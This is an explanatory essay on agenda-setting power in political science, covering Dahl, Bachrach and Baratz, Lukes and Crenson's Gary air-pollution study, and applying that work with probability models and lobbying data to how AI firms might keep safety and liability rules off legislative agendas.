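# How agenda-setting power keeps AI safety and liability questions out of legislative debate

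## What agenda power is and how it can be shown

Agenda-setting power is the ability to influence which questions a legislature takes up, as distinct from the ability to win once it votes. The agenda is the set of questions the legislature is considering at a given time, and it is always much shorter than the list of questions people would like to raise. Time is limited, committee chairs choose which bills to hear, and party leaders choose which ones reach the floor. Since the 1950s, political scientists have argued over how much of this selection comes from ordinary limits on time and interest, and how much comes from people who would lose if a question came up.

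Many proposed laws on artificial intelligence (AI) involve either safety rules or liability. A safety rule sets duties for AI developers in advance, such as testing a model before release or reporting serious incidents. Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm after it has happened. Both can cost developers money, and large developers have lobbyists, technical staff and campaign funds they can use to influence what legislators discuss. It is hard to establish whether they have kept either question out of debate, because a question that never reaches a legislature leaves no vote, no transcript and often no bill.

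### Counting who wins

The theory of agenda power grew out of a dispute about American cities. In the 1950s the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small elite ran the United States, and the sociologist Floyd Hunter argued the same about Atlanta. Hunter wrote that the city's powerful men kept down public discussion of any issue they had not approved. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, replied in 1958 that neither had tested the claim against specific cases. *Power* (Lukes, 2005) records the test Dahl wanted, which required a well-defined elite, a fair sample of key decisions in which that elite wanted something other groups did not, and proof that the elite regularly got its way.

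Dahl (1961), in *Who Governs?*, took this approach to New Haven, Connecticut. There was some reason to suspect an elite there, since in 1957 the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's real property. Dahl chose three areas (urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations) and noted for each decision who had initiated the proposal that won, who had vetoed someone else's, and whose proposals had failed. He counted the people with the largest share of successes as the most influential, and found that they differed from area to area. Wealth, office, popularity and social standing were all still unequal, but they were no longer concentrated in the same few people, as they had been under the patricians who ran the city before 1840. Dahl called this "dispersed inequalities", and the conclusion is usually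 called pluralism.

Anyone can check a tally of this kind, but it includes only the questions that somebody managed to bring to a decision. Dahl concluded that almost any dissatisfied group could find a spokesman in New Haven politics. Lukes objects that Dahl based this conclusion on groups that had succeeded in entering politics and never looked at failed attempts. A study of AI law that counted only recorded votes would likewise leave out the questions that never reached a vote.

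Some of the later criticism of Dahl was unfair. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, points out that the critics focused on one of six working measures of influence in Dahl's book. Dahl's general definition, on which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do, also covers control of the agenda. If Baldwin is right, and the texts seem to support him, the dispute is mostly about method, because everyone agrees that keeping a question off the agenda can be an exercise of power, but cases of it are difficult to find.

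### Organization and the second face of power

Schattschneider (1957) argued in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, that a modern society has billions of potential conflicts but only a few become significant. Institutions largely determine which ones do. One of the surest ways to stop a conflict from growing is to provide no arena for it, or no public agency with the power to act on it. This reasoning underlies his best-known phrase, "organization is the mobilization of bias". The mobilization of bias is the set of values, routines and rules in an institution that favour some questions and groups over others.

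Schattschneider also thought, as he said in the address, that opponents rarely agree on what the issue is, because whoever defines the alternatives has already gained a good deal. A debate about how to keep a national lead in AI offers legislators different choices from a debate about who pays when a chatbot harms a child. He also thought that the greatest danger to any conflict is bigger, unrelated conflicts that take away the public's attention. A bill on AI audits can die because a budget fight used up the session, even if its opponents did nothing.

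The scope of a conflict, meaning how many people it draws in, also matters. Schattschneider developed this idea in his 1960 book *The Semi-Sovereign People*, which the handbook article *E. E. Schattschneider* describes as an analysis of the struggle between "privatization" and "socialization" of issues. The side that is losing a private dispute has a reason to bring in more people, for example in a legislature, while the winning side would like to keep the dispute private.

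Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used this idea to criticize Dahl. In 1962 they argued that power has two faces, one that shows in decisions and another that keeps decisions from arising. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they define nondecision-making as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. They distinguish this from deciding not to act. A council that debates a proposal and shelves it has made a decision, whereas in nondecision-making the grievance never becomes an issue that calls for one.

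Their example is Springdale, a small town that two sociologists had studied. The school administrators there had real grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote, and that nonprofessionals held most of the leading posts. Since nobody had ruled against them, a tally of the town's decisions would not include their grievances.

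Bachrach and Baratz are stricter than most later writers about the word "power". For them A has power over B only if the two disagree, B complies, and B complies for fear of a sanction. A threat has this effect under four conditions:

- B knows what A expects.
- B regards the threatened loss as a loss.
- B minds that loss more than what compliance would cost.
- B believes that A would carry the threat out.

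Any of these can fail in a legislature. Bachrach and Baratz note that a president's threat to campaign against a member of Congress is useless if the member thinks it would win him votes. The same goes for a technology company's threat to spend against a legislator whose voters dislike technology companies. A legislator who drops a clause because a company's engineers have persuaded her that it would not work has not yielded to a threat. Bachrach and Baratz would call that authority, which they treat as nearly the opposite of power.

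### Anticipated reactions

A powerful actor can shape what people propose without acting or voicing a threat, because people adjust their proposals to what they expect the actor to do. The political scientist Carl Friedrich named this the rule of anticipated reactions, and it has since become the standard explanation of how a company can keep a question off an agenda while staying silent.

Bachrach and Baratz, however, use the rule to warn against inferring power from agreement. If B regularly goes along with A's proposals, A may have power over B, or A may be trimming every proposal to what B will accept. A president who sends Congress only the bills a majority already likes will see all of them become law, but their passage is not evidence of his power over Congress. They add in a footnote that B may give in to what he thinks A wants and discover afterwards that he misread A, or that A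 never meant to punish anyone.

Both sides could cite New Haven's urban renewal programme as evidence. Mayor Richard Lee had a Citizens Action Commission of local notables to support the programme, and it did not object to his proposals. Dahl counted this as evidence that business did not dominate renewal. His critics answered that Lee may have proposed nothing that businessmen would think worth opposing. Wolfinger (1971), who had observed Lee and his lieutenants directly, replied in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* that the mayor had converted and co-opted the commission, and that by the early 1960s it was reputed to be under his control. The commission's silence fits either account, so choosing between them requires evidence of who was adjusting to whom, and Wolfinger had some from his observations.

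AI legislation presents the same ambiguity. When a company endorses a mild transparency law and the law passes, the company may have shaped it, or may have settled for the mildest law it thought the legislature would accept. A legislator who leaves liability out of a draft may fear the industry, or may doubt that her colleagues would vote for it whatever the industry did. A reputation for power is weak evidence of which explanation is right. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle that identified a "power structure" of big businessmen by their reputation. Most of them favoured a proposed right-to-work law, which would have banned compulsory union membership, but were afraid to say so in public, and the measure lost.

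### Can anyone test the idea?

In 1971 Wolfinger wrote that nobody had done field research explicitly on nondecisions, not even the people who invented the concept, and he blamed the concept itself. He argued that it rested on unrealistic assumptions about political life, that it required data researchers would find hard or impossible to get, and that even the data they could get would not support sensible conclusions about who held power. He added that researchers were already studying the useful parts, such as the effect of different forms of government on policy, without the concept.

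Wolfinger was harsher still about the definition in Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 book, *Power and Poverty*, which made a nondecision any decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. He remarked that by this definition a decision-maker commits a nondecision every time he wins. In their Baltimore research, Bachrach and Baratz counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions, so the term rules out very little.

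Choosing which silences to study is also a problem. According to Lukes, the political scientist Nelson Polsby observed that for every event there are infinitely many things that did not happen, and thought it improper for an outsider to pick out the ones that matter if the residents do not care about them. Wolfinger argued that when a theory of people's interests predicts that they will demand something and they do not, either power stopped them or the theory is wrong, and he saw no way to tell which.

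*Nondecisions and Power* (Debnam 1975) makes a different criticism, that the concept of nondecisions conflates covert control with the general mobilization of bias. Someone who exercises covert control picks a target, but a biased procedure need not single anyone out and can harm the people it is supposed to benefit. The paper also argues that researchers could study whatever the new concept was meant to cover by studying decisions in the ordinary way.

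Bachrach and Baratz responded in their 1963 article to the charge that nobody can observe a nonevent. They granted that a nondecision is invisible, but said that an observer can identify the latent issue and the rules and values that bear on it, and can study the effect of one on the other. *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), their reply to Debnam, goes further. It argues that in a reasonably stable polity the people who shape or reinforce its norms, precedents, myths and procedures exercise more power than those who make decisions or even those who set agendas. Studies of decisions miss this kind of power because they treat the norms and procedures as given. A note to the reply also points out that Debnam contradicts himself by saying both that the study of decisions can observe such acts and that they are nonevents which nobody can observe.

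The reply makes a good case for studying institutions as well as votes, but it does much less to answer Debnam's distinction, which is worth keeping for AI law. Most bills in the US Congress die without a floor vote, and the procedures that stop a bill requiring AI audits also stop bills that AI companies want. The death of an audit bill therefore shows only that the procedure is hard to get through. Showing that a company used the procedure requires further evidence.

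### What a claim of exclusion needs

Lukes argues that one person can exercise power over another by shaping what the other wants, so that no grievance arises. He calls this the third dimension of power, after winning decisions and keeping issues from being decided. Bachrach and Baratz had held that where no conflict exists, open or hidden, an observer must presume that people agree. Lukes objects that this rules out manipulated agreement by definition. Bachrach and Baratz partly conceded this in their 1975 reply. They suspected that their own idea of interests was still too narrow, and wondered whether the mistake was to rely on what people say they want.

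The third dimension is the hardest to prove and the easiest to abuse, because an analyst can always say that people who disagree with him have been misled. Lukes's attempt to make such claims more rigorous is useful for the simpler cases too. He argues that every claim that somebody exercised power implies a counterfactual: without A, B would have thought or acted differently. In an open fight everyone can see what the loser wanted, but where there is no fight the researcher has to work out what B would otherwise have thought or done.

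Showing that A kept a question off the agenda means giving a reason to think it would otherwise have come up. For AI, the reason might be a draft bill, a petition, an expert report asking for a rule, or a surge of proposals after a scandal. Lukes recommends watching what people do when the usual pressure on them relaxes, or when they see an opening. It also means identifying the mechanism by which A blocked the question, such as a meeting followed by a deletion, or a credible threat to fund an opponent. Lukes also counts inaction as a mechanism if acting would have had a definite effect. The best support for both points comes from a comparison case in which similar people faced a similar problem, the alleged power was weaker, and the question did get through. Lukes's model is Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in American cities, which compared a town with one dominant steel company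 with a neighbouring town that had several.

This is harder to show for AI than for dirty air, partly because people have more than one interest. Lukes says it is reasonable to expect that people would rather not be poisoned, but he repeatedly adds the assumption that clean air would not put them out of work. Baldwin objects that this assumption is the central issue. Likewise, a poll in which most people want safe AI does not show that they would support a particular law if it was likely to reduce investment or the supply of useful products, so the counterfactual has to include those losses.

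The other complication is that several companies may act at once. If two developers each had enough influence over a committee chair to stop a bill, and both pressed the chair to stop it, the bill would have died even if only one of them had done so. Lukes calls this an "operative" exercise of power, and reserves "effective" for cases in which one actor's intervention changes the result. A researcher who considers each company separately will find that the bill would have died without that company's pressure, even though the companies together killed it.

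### Where in the process a question drops out

The 1970 definition that annoyed Wolfinger did have one practical virtue, which is that it separates the points at which a demand can be blocked or weakened. In the passage that Lukes quotes, Bachrach and Baratz say that a demand can be suppressed before anyone voices it, kept hidden, stopped before it reaches the place of decision, or damaged when officials carry the decision out. A version of this list with four stages is convenient for studying legislation because the evidence at each stage is so different.

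At the earliest stage, nobody formulates the demand. People may be uneasy about AI without ever thinking of compulsory audits or a right to sue. Lukes's third dimension of power would operate here, and researchers can observe almost nothing except the contrast with another place or period in which people did make the demand.

At the next stage, somebody formulates the demand but no legislator introduces it. This may leave a paper trail, such as a model bill from a campaign group, a promise in a party manifesto, or a legislator's later account of why she held back. Anticipated reactions have most of their effect at this stage, but so do ordinary judgements that a bill is premature or badly drafted, and the trail has to be good enough to tell the two apart.

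A bill can also exist and never get a vote. Gatekeeping is the power to keep it from one. Committees, leaders and sometimes executives hold this power, and formal models treat it as a choice between the bill and the status quo, the law that stays in force if the legislature does nothing. The public record usually shows who held this power but seldom why they used it. Strictly, a chair who reads a bill and refuses to schedule it has made a decision, so this stage fits the 1970 definition better than the 1963 one. It still belongs with the other stages because the legislature as a whole never gets to decide.

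Finally, a provision can be dropped from a bill that goes on to pass. Exclusion at this stage is the easiest to document, because anyone can compare the successive drafts, and perhaps the easiest to overlook, because news coverage focuses on the law's passage. Comparing drafts shows what was removed and when, but not why. A sponsor may have given up a liability clause to win over colleagues who disliked it on the merits. Proposal power, the ability to choose the text that others can only accept or reject, matters a great deal here because members who would have voted for the clause may never get the chance.

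If a legislature debates a safety rule and votes it down, the defeat is not a nondecision. The companies that opposed the rule may well have shown power, but Dahl's method already measures that kind of power. The same is true when a governor vetoes a bill that both chambers have passed. Without this limit, the concept would cover every loss, which was Wolfinger's complaint.

### Safety rules and liability

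When a legislature does not take up AI, the effects on safety rules and liability law differ. Safety rules set requirements for developers to meet before anything goes wrong, and a public official normally enforces them. The official needs enough technical knowledge to say what a developer should test or report. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who have a reason to take care because a court may later order them to pay. An injured person usually has to bring the case and prove that the developer's conduct or product caused the harm, which is difficult when only the developer can inspect the system. Some statutes create a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the statute instead of waiting for an official to enforce it. Liability also deters poorly when the harm would exceed what the company could pay.

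Keeping a question off the agenda preserves the status quo, which differs for safety and liability. Until a legislature or an agency acts, developers generally have no binding duty to test a new AI model or publish a safety plan, so a developer that dislikes such duties benefits from inaction. Liability already exists in some form, because courts can apply general law on negligence and defective products to AI without a new statute, although nobody can be sure how they will rule. A developer worried about those rulings may want the legislature to pass a liability shield, a law that protects companies from certain suits if they meet set conditions. In that case, injured people and their lawyers do better if the question never comes up.

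## Gary and East Chicago: air pollution under one steel company and under several

In 1971, the same year that Wolfinger complained about the lack of field research on nondecisions, the political scientist Matthew Crenson published a field study of them, *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*. Lukes took this book as his model. Crenson wanted to know why some American cities made a political issue of dirty air much later than others. Neither pollution levels nor the social makeup of the populations fully explained the difference.

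### Thirteen years apart

Crenson compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949, 13 years before Gary did in 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party organization. Gary had a strong party organization and one dominant company, United States Steel. *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters* (Greer, 1974), an article on Gary's water pollution, reports that the company built both the mill and the city, neither of which existed before 1906.

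For a long time nobody in Gary pushed for a rule on air pollution. Crenson attributed this to anticipated reactions. In a passage Lukes quotes, Crenson says US Steel's reputation for power, "unsupported by acts of power", was enough to keep the issue from emerging. East Chicago's ordinance makes this more convincing. Gary had that example next door for thirteen years, so ignorance of the remedy is a poor explanation for the delay.

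Campaigners eventually pushed for an air pollution ordinance, but for some years they could not get US Steel to take a position. One of them remembered executives who would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible, and do nothing either way. He thought a fight might have accomplished something. Without an opponent, the campaigners had little chance of widening the conflict in the way Schattschneider described. If the company had publicly opposed the ordinance, the newspapers would have had a dispute to report and councillors would have had to choose a side.

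When Gary finally acted, Crenson argues, US Steel influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on it. This is the hardest part of his account to establish, because it requires some idea of what the drafters would have written if they had not had the company in mind. Lukes says that US Steel did all this without entering the political arena, but a passage he quotes from Crenson makes the weaker claim that the company "seldom intervened directly" in the deliberations.

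Air pollution became an issue largely because the state or federal government was threatening to act, not because the company's reputation had faded. A city council has less to lose by regulating its main employer if someone else is about to do so anyway, and the employer has less to gain by moving to the next town. The 1962 date therefore partly reflects when the outside pressure arrived, and comparing the two dates cannot separate the effect of that timing from the effect of US Steel's hold on the city.

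### What the officials feared

Greer's article shows more clearly what people in Gary thought might happen if they crossed the company. The mill's sewers emptied more than 600 million gallons of water a day into the Grand Calumet River and Lake Michigan, yet water pollution had never been a public issue in local politics until Richard Hatcher raised it in his 1967 campaign for mayor. Hatcher promised a local ordinance, but nothing came of it after he won. Greer reports an unspoken fear in City Hall that pressure over water pollution might make US Steel leave Gary. He thinks the fear had some basis, because the cost of pollution equipment often played a part in decisions to close older mills.

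Lukes assumed that clean air would not cost people their jobs, but Gary's officials plainly doubted that they could count on that. Their silence may partly have reflected a trade-off that many residents would have accepted if asked. An open debate about an ordinance would have been the way to find out, but for years Gary did not have one.

Fear of the company was also only one of five reasons Greer gives for the inaction on water. Hatcher had no council majority in his first term and did not control the Board of Health for three years. His senior aides gave the matter a very low priority, City Hall knew little about what was happening to the river, and there was no significant local pressure to act. The lack of a majority cannot have been decisive, because Hatcher later gained one and still passed nothing. Local pressure was lacking because Gary drew its drinking water from three miles out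 in the lake, and the current carried the mill's waste away from the intake and towards Chicago.

On air pollution, by contrast, Hatcher's administration made what Greer calls serious efforts, with moderate success, and a court upheld the city air pollution board's strong order against the mill. So by the early 1970s Gary, a city dominated by US Steel, was fighting over one kind of pollution and leaving the other alone. The company's dominance alone cannot explain that difference. How directly each kind harmed local people must have mattered too.

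### Fifty-one cities

Two cities can suggest a hypothesis but can hardly test it, as Crenson recognized. He went on to analyse interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, which he collected with help from researchers at the National Opinion Research Center. Lukes reports the main results:

- The air pollution issue tended not to flourish in cities where industry had a reputation for power.
- Its chances were also lower where industry stayed silent about dirty air.
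- A strong party organization generally held the issue back. Where industry had a great reputation for power, however, a strong party improved the issue's chances.

Crenson explained the role of parties by what they had to gain. American party machines sought specific benefits that they could hand out to supporters, but clean air is a collective good that reaches everyone, however they voted. Its costs fall on a few companies with strong reason to resist, while its benefits are spread so thinly that support tends to be weak. A machine would normally ignore pollution for these reasons. But if local industry had influence that party leaders wanted, they might take up the issue to bargain for some of it.

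Crenson's most original finding is that issues affect one another. Cities where business and industrial development was a local concern tended to ignore dirty air, while collective issues tended to promote other collective issues. Crenson concluded that activists who put one issue on the agenda may drive others off it, and he used this against the pluralists, who had assumed that issues rise and fall independently. If he is right, a company can benefit when other issues crowd the agenda, even if it did nothing to put them there. Gary's later history only partly fits this. Greer says that what energy there was for environmental reform went into air pollution and left little for water, but by Crenson's reasoning one collective issue should have helped the other.

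The interviews make the argument much stronger than the two cities could alone, but cause and effect could be reversed in both findings about industry, and the data would show the same association. A company has no reason to speak about an ordinance that nobody has proposed, so its silence may be a result of inaction on the issue as well as a cause. Political leaders may also conclude that local industry is powerful because nobody regulates it.

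Reputation is weak evidence of actual power, as Wolfinger's Seattle example showed, but this weakness matters less here because Crenson's explanation is about reputation. If a councillor shelves a proposal because she believes the steel company would defeat it, her belief stops the proposal whether or not she is right. The interviews cannot show whether such a belief was accurate, which matters for any claim that industry had actual power and not only a reputation for it.

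### Power or luck?

Critics of pluralism praised Crenson's book. Bachrach and Baratz called it a "first-rate comparative study" in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*. Lukes thought it went beyond their work because it took inaction seriously, looked at institutions as well as individuals, and considered how political practices can stop people from turning a vague discontent into a demand. He added, however, that a fuller explanation of Gary would need to include other institutional and ideological factors.

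The most searching criticism came later, from the political scientist Keith Dowding. He argues that Gary's residents faced a collective action problem. On the standard reasoning, which goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, a person has reason to join a campaign only if

*pB + D > C*

where *B* is what clean air is worth to that person, *p* is the chance that his or her own effort decides the outcome, *D* is any satisfaction in taking part, and *C* is the cost of doing so. In a large city *p* is close to zero, so most people stay at home even if they care about the air and nobody is stopping them. Dowding, Dunleavy and colleagues, in *Rational choice and community power structures*, argue that pluralists and their radical critics both misread power because they ignore this problem.

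Dowding calls US Steel's position "systematic luck". A group is lucky if it gets what it wants without trying, and systematically lucky if this happens predictably because of how society is arranged. He also warns against a "blame fallacy", the inference that if people are powerless, somebody must be holding them down.

Residents of East Chicago had to breathe the air too, so the collective action problem alone cannot explain why their city acted first. Dowding attributes the difference in timing to individuals. East Chicago had an unusually able person in the public attorney's office, whose colleagues could not understand why he had not taken better-paid private work. Gary later had a persistent campaigner who was looking for an issue and had a respiratory disease. This explanation is plausible and hard to refute with only two cities, but it fits the larger sample less well. The chance presence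 of determined people would not explain why the issue did worse where industry had a reputation for power. Such a reputation may also mean that campaigners need more determination, in which case both explanations are partly right.

Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reply to Dowding's theory in general. They argue that calling a regular advantage "luck" leaves it unexplained. They point out that people acquire reputations through demonstrations of power, connections with other powerful people, and access to the media, not by chance. They also defend counting inaction as an exercise of power, as long as the actor could feasibly have acted and can be held responsible. They add that the powerful may have helped create collective action problems, for example by making it harder to organize.

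Much of this disagreement is about responsibility, and the two sides could accept nearly all the same facts about Gary. The choice of word still affects the remedy. Paying for a campaign or appointing an official to speak for residents would help if they could not organize, but it might not help if the company's reputation frightened everyone off, because a paid campaigner might be frightened too.

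Lukes and Haglund quote Dowding's test for telling power from luck, which is that a powerful group can respond when someone challenges its interests and a merely lucky one cannot. US Steel was able to respond on water pollution. When an Indiana board ordered it in August 1970 to stop discharging inadequately treated waste, the company asked for a rehearing and then appealed, and a court sent the case back. Federal authorities had already extended its deadline for action twice, from the end of 1968 to the end of 1970. A federal prosecution succeeded in 1972, with a fine of $5,000. By Dowding's test this looks like power, although the company was also lucky, in the everyday sense, that the board's errors included failing to take a transcript of its first hearing. These events came years after the 1962 ordinance and concerned water, so they are indirect evidence about the long silence over air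 pollution.

### One company or several

The comparison suggests that an industry of many firms, such as AI, would find it harder than a single dominant company to keep a question off the agenda by reputation alone. East Chicago's steel companies presumably had much the same interest as US Steel in avoiding the cost of cleaner air, but the city regulated them anyway. Perhaps no single company could have ruined the town by leaving, or perhaps officials found several companies' reactions harder to predict than one company's. Crenson's comparison is consistent with both explanations but cannot confirm either.

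The main difficulty is that the two cities also differed in party organization. The larger sample of 51 cities helps a little. If a strong party improves the issue's chances wherever industry has a great reputation for power, then Gary's party should have hastened the ordinance, and US Steel becomes the likelier cause of the delay. But a tendency across the sample may not hold in Gary, and Crenson's explanation of the two cities counts Gary's strong party among the obstacles.

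The findings from the 51 cities also do not settle whether the number of companies matters, because they concern industry's reputation, which can belong to one company or be shared by several. A proper test would need cities with one dominant company and a weak party, cities with several companies and a strong party, and enough of each that one gifted city attorney could not determine the result.

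## How many firms can keep an issue off the agenda

Until someone assembles such a sample, simple probability can suggest what to look for. Companies can keep a question off an agenda by staying quiet, as US Steel did in Gary, or by blocking it, for example by persuading a committee chair not to schedule a bill. Having more firms should make silence less likely, because every firm must stay quiet, and a block more likely, because it takes only one firm that is able and willing to pay for it.

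### Silence and blocking

Suppose each firm in an industry independently stays quiet about a proposed rule with probability 0.9. Then all *n* firms stay quiet with probability 0.9^*n*. If each firm would likewise independently block the rule with probability 0.3, at least one blocks it with probability 1 − 0.7^*n*. The values 0.9 and 0.3 are hypothetical.

| Number of firms | All stay quiet | At least one blocks |
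|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.97 |

As an industry grows from one firm to ten, it therefore becomes much less able to keep an issue quiet, but much more able to block a rule. Any firm can end the silence by attacking the rule in public or by supporting it to burden a competitor. East Chicago had several steel companies and acted before Gary, which fits the result for silence but not the one for blocking. According to the second column, its companies should have found it easier than US Steel did to stop an ordinance. Perhaps none of them tried, or none could have succeeded alone.

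A single AI firm can stop a bill only if some gatekeeper will act on its wishes and no equally persuasive firm pushes the other way. It also has to succeed in every venue that could take up the question. If companies have a 0.97 probability of blocking a rule in each US state, and the states decide independently, the probability of blocking it is 0.74 across ten states and 0.22 across all fifty. Companies that dislike state rules therefore have a strong reason to seek preemption, in which a federal law overrides those rules.

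### Waiting for someone else to pay

Keeping a rule off the agenda benefits every firm that opposes it, including those that paid nothing, so each may wait for another to act. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. In his model, any one of *n* players can secure a benefit *v* for everyone by paying a cost *c*, which is smaller than *v*.

A firm that acts receives *v − c* for certain. A firm that waits receives *v* if at least one of the others acts, and nothing otherwise. Let *q* be the probability that any one firm waits. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where all firms randomize in the same way and none can do better by changing, acting and waiting must be worth the same:

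*v − c = v(1 − q^(n−1))*

This gives *q^(n−1) = c/v*, so each firm waits with probability *(c/v)^(1/(n−1))*. The probability that nobody acts is *q^n*, which equals *(c/v)^(n/(n−1))*. If blocking costs a fifth of what it is worth to each firm, this probability is 0.04 with two firms and 0.13 with five, and it approaches 0.2 as the number of firms grows. A lone firm would always act, because *v* exceeds *c*.

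The two models disagree because the first fixes each firm's chance of blocking at 0.3, regardless of the number of firms. In the volunteer's dilemma, that chance falls as firms join, from 0.8 with two firms to 0.33 with five and 0.16 with ten. This more than cancels the advantage of having more potential blockers. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) reports the same pattern for animals that can warn a group about a predator. If giving the alarm has a cost of 0.3 and the damage if none does so is 1, the chance that no animal gives the alarm rises from 0.09 in a group of two to 0.29 in a group of fifty.

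Free-riding has a modest effect when blocking is cheap. If the cost is a fifth of the benefit (*c/v* = 0.2), the probability that at least one of ten firms blocks the issue is still 0.83. If the cost is four fifths of the benefit, the probability that none does is 0.64 with two firms and 0.76 with five. Free-riding should therefore matter most for expensive efforts, such as a national advertising campaign, and least for cheap ones, such as a meeting with a committee chair whom a company's lobbyists already know.

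Experiments suggest that the model overstates the problem. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (2017), Goeree, Holt and Smith found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that outcomes with no volunteer became rarer, which it does not predict. They could account for this by adding random noise to the choices in the model. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (2017), Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo gave all but one member of each group a $10 bonus and asked who would give up some money to help the member without one. Between 15 and 36 percent volunteered at the first possible moment, depending on the cost and whether donors would be named, even though others could have helped instead.

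Those people were being generous, which is a poor guide to how a lobbying department behaves. But a company can still have a selfish reason to act without waiting for others, such as having much more at stake than they do. Archetti notes that when costs differ, the player with the lowest cost will volunteer first. Companies in the same industry seldom have equal stakes and costs, and one that already has a hundred lobbyists pays little extra to send one of them to another meeting.

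Companies sometimes fail to act when they should. In a book review, Wilson (2001) describes Sandra Suárez's study of the large tax breaks that drug companies received for producing in Puerto Rico. The companies did not mobilize fully in the 1970s, and the government restricted the breaks. They organized much more effectively in 1986 and 1993. American Affairs' *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying* gives another example from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks in most of the countries studied waited, hoping the government would step in and bear the cost. The government did so because it could not let the banks collapse, so the banks lost little by waiting, and their interests prevailed without much lobbying for a rescue.

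### What links the firms' choices

The least realistic part of the simple model is its assumption that firms decide independently. If a common influence makes ten firms all do the same thing half of the time, and they decide independently the rest of the time, the probability of silence rises from 0.35 to 0.62 and the probability of a block falls from 0.97 to 0.64. Common influences make an industry behave more like a single company, which makes silence more likely and, in this calculation, a block less likely.

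A trade association can solve the volunteer's dilemma by dividing the cost of blocking an issue and deciding who will do it. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to engage with governments on AI policy, but Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that it did not plan to lobby. Two broader associations do lobby. TechNet spent $440,000 and NetChoice spent $60,000 in Washington between April and June 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Meta alone spent nearly $6 million, so the companies mostly lobby for themselves, but they share some lobbyists. Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, 31 of whom worked for two or more of the six.

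An association whose members disagree may be unable to say much. Wilson describes Cathie Jo Martin's finding that an American business group such as the Chamber of Commerce risks losing members to a rival whenever it agrees to a compromise. By the same reasoning, an AI association with members on both sides of a safety bill would do best to avoid the subject. Its silence would then come from conflict among its members, but it would look to an outsider much like the silence of a united industry.

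Investors with stakes in several companies gain from a block whichever company pays for it. Archetti models a similar situation in which each animal also values what its relatives gain. Giving the others' gains a weight of *r* changes the benefit *v* in the formula to *v(1 + r(n−1))*. With *c/v* at 0.2, raising *r* from 0 to 0.1 reduces the chance that none of ten players acts from 0.17 to 0.08. Shared ownership is only loosely like kinship, since a fund with a minority stake may have no say in lobbying. But investors can also act directly. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) reported in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz joined a co-founder of OpenAI in funding a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections.

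Most developers also rely on the same suppliers, mainly Nvidia for chips and a few large companies for data centres. A supplier that would lose orders under a strict rule might block it even if every developer was waiting for someone else to do it. But a company that sells to all the developers has a reason to stay out of fights among them.

Fear of lawsuits is probably the strongest influence the companies share. If an executive tells a legislature that AI products are dangerous without a certain safeguard, an injured person's lawyer may later use the statement against the company. Each company therefore has a reason to speak carefully, even if it would like a rule requiring the safeguard. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) linked the $20 million that 11 technology companies and their associations spent on lobbying in early 2026 to their defeats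 in court. The timing is consistent with that link, but the same companies were already spending about as much a year earlier.

### Business unity and public attention

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that larger groups are worse at providing goods that all their members share. Business is the most active part of the interest-group community, which he attributed to its division into many small industries. The political scientist Wendy Hansen and her co-authors write that a firm in a market with few competitors can rationally act alone or with others. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics lists two conditions that can make collective action possible: small numbers and a "selective incentive", a reward that only contributors receive, such as a trade association's data or contacts.

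For decades, quantitative studies mostly failed to confirm Olson's view that concentrated industries organize more easily. *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups* then found that such industries are more likely to have politically active associations. An active association may not succeed, but the finding supports the view that a few large AI companies can organize more easily than thousands of small software firms. The people an AI rule would protect are a far larger group than either, so the collective action problem Dowding saw in Gary is much worse for them than for the companies.

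Companies that can organize still do not always win. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) examines the rules on corporate takeovers in several countries and concludes that managers usually got the rules they wanted because few other people were paying attention. Culpepper attributes their influence to superior lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, and gives campaign donations little weight. His main finding, which he states in the concluding chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that business power falls as the public pays more attention to an issue (its political salience).

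Legislators are especially likely to defer to expertise on AI. In *AI titans influencing regulation* (Chalfant, 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security says that governments are so far behind that "they often don't know what questions to ask". If he is right, companies can influence the agenda even when they answer questions honestly, because they also choose which problems to mention. Culpepper allows an exception when businesses disagree. A legislator who hears from one developer that a test is impractical can ask another developer that already runs it, an option a councillor in Gary did not have.

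Mark Smith (2000) found in *American Business and Political Power* that when American business unites on an issue, it loses in Congress unless the public is on its side. The issues that unite companies, such as taxes, air pollution and product liability, also receive the most media attention, and legislators then respond to voters. According to Wilson, the less united business is, the more likely it is to win. A dispute over a technical standard, for example, may interest a few companies and nobody else.

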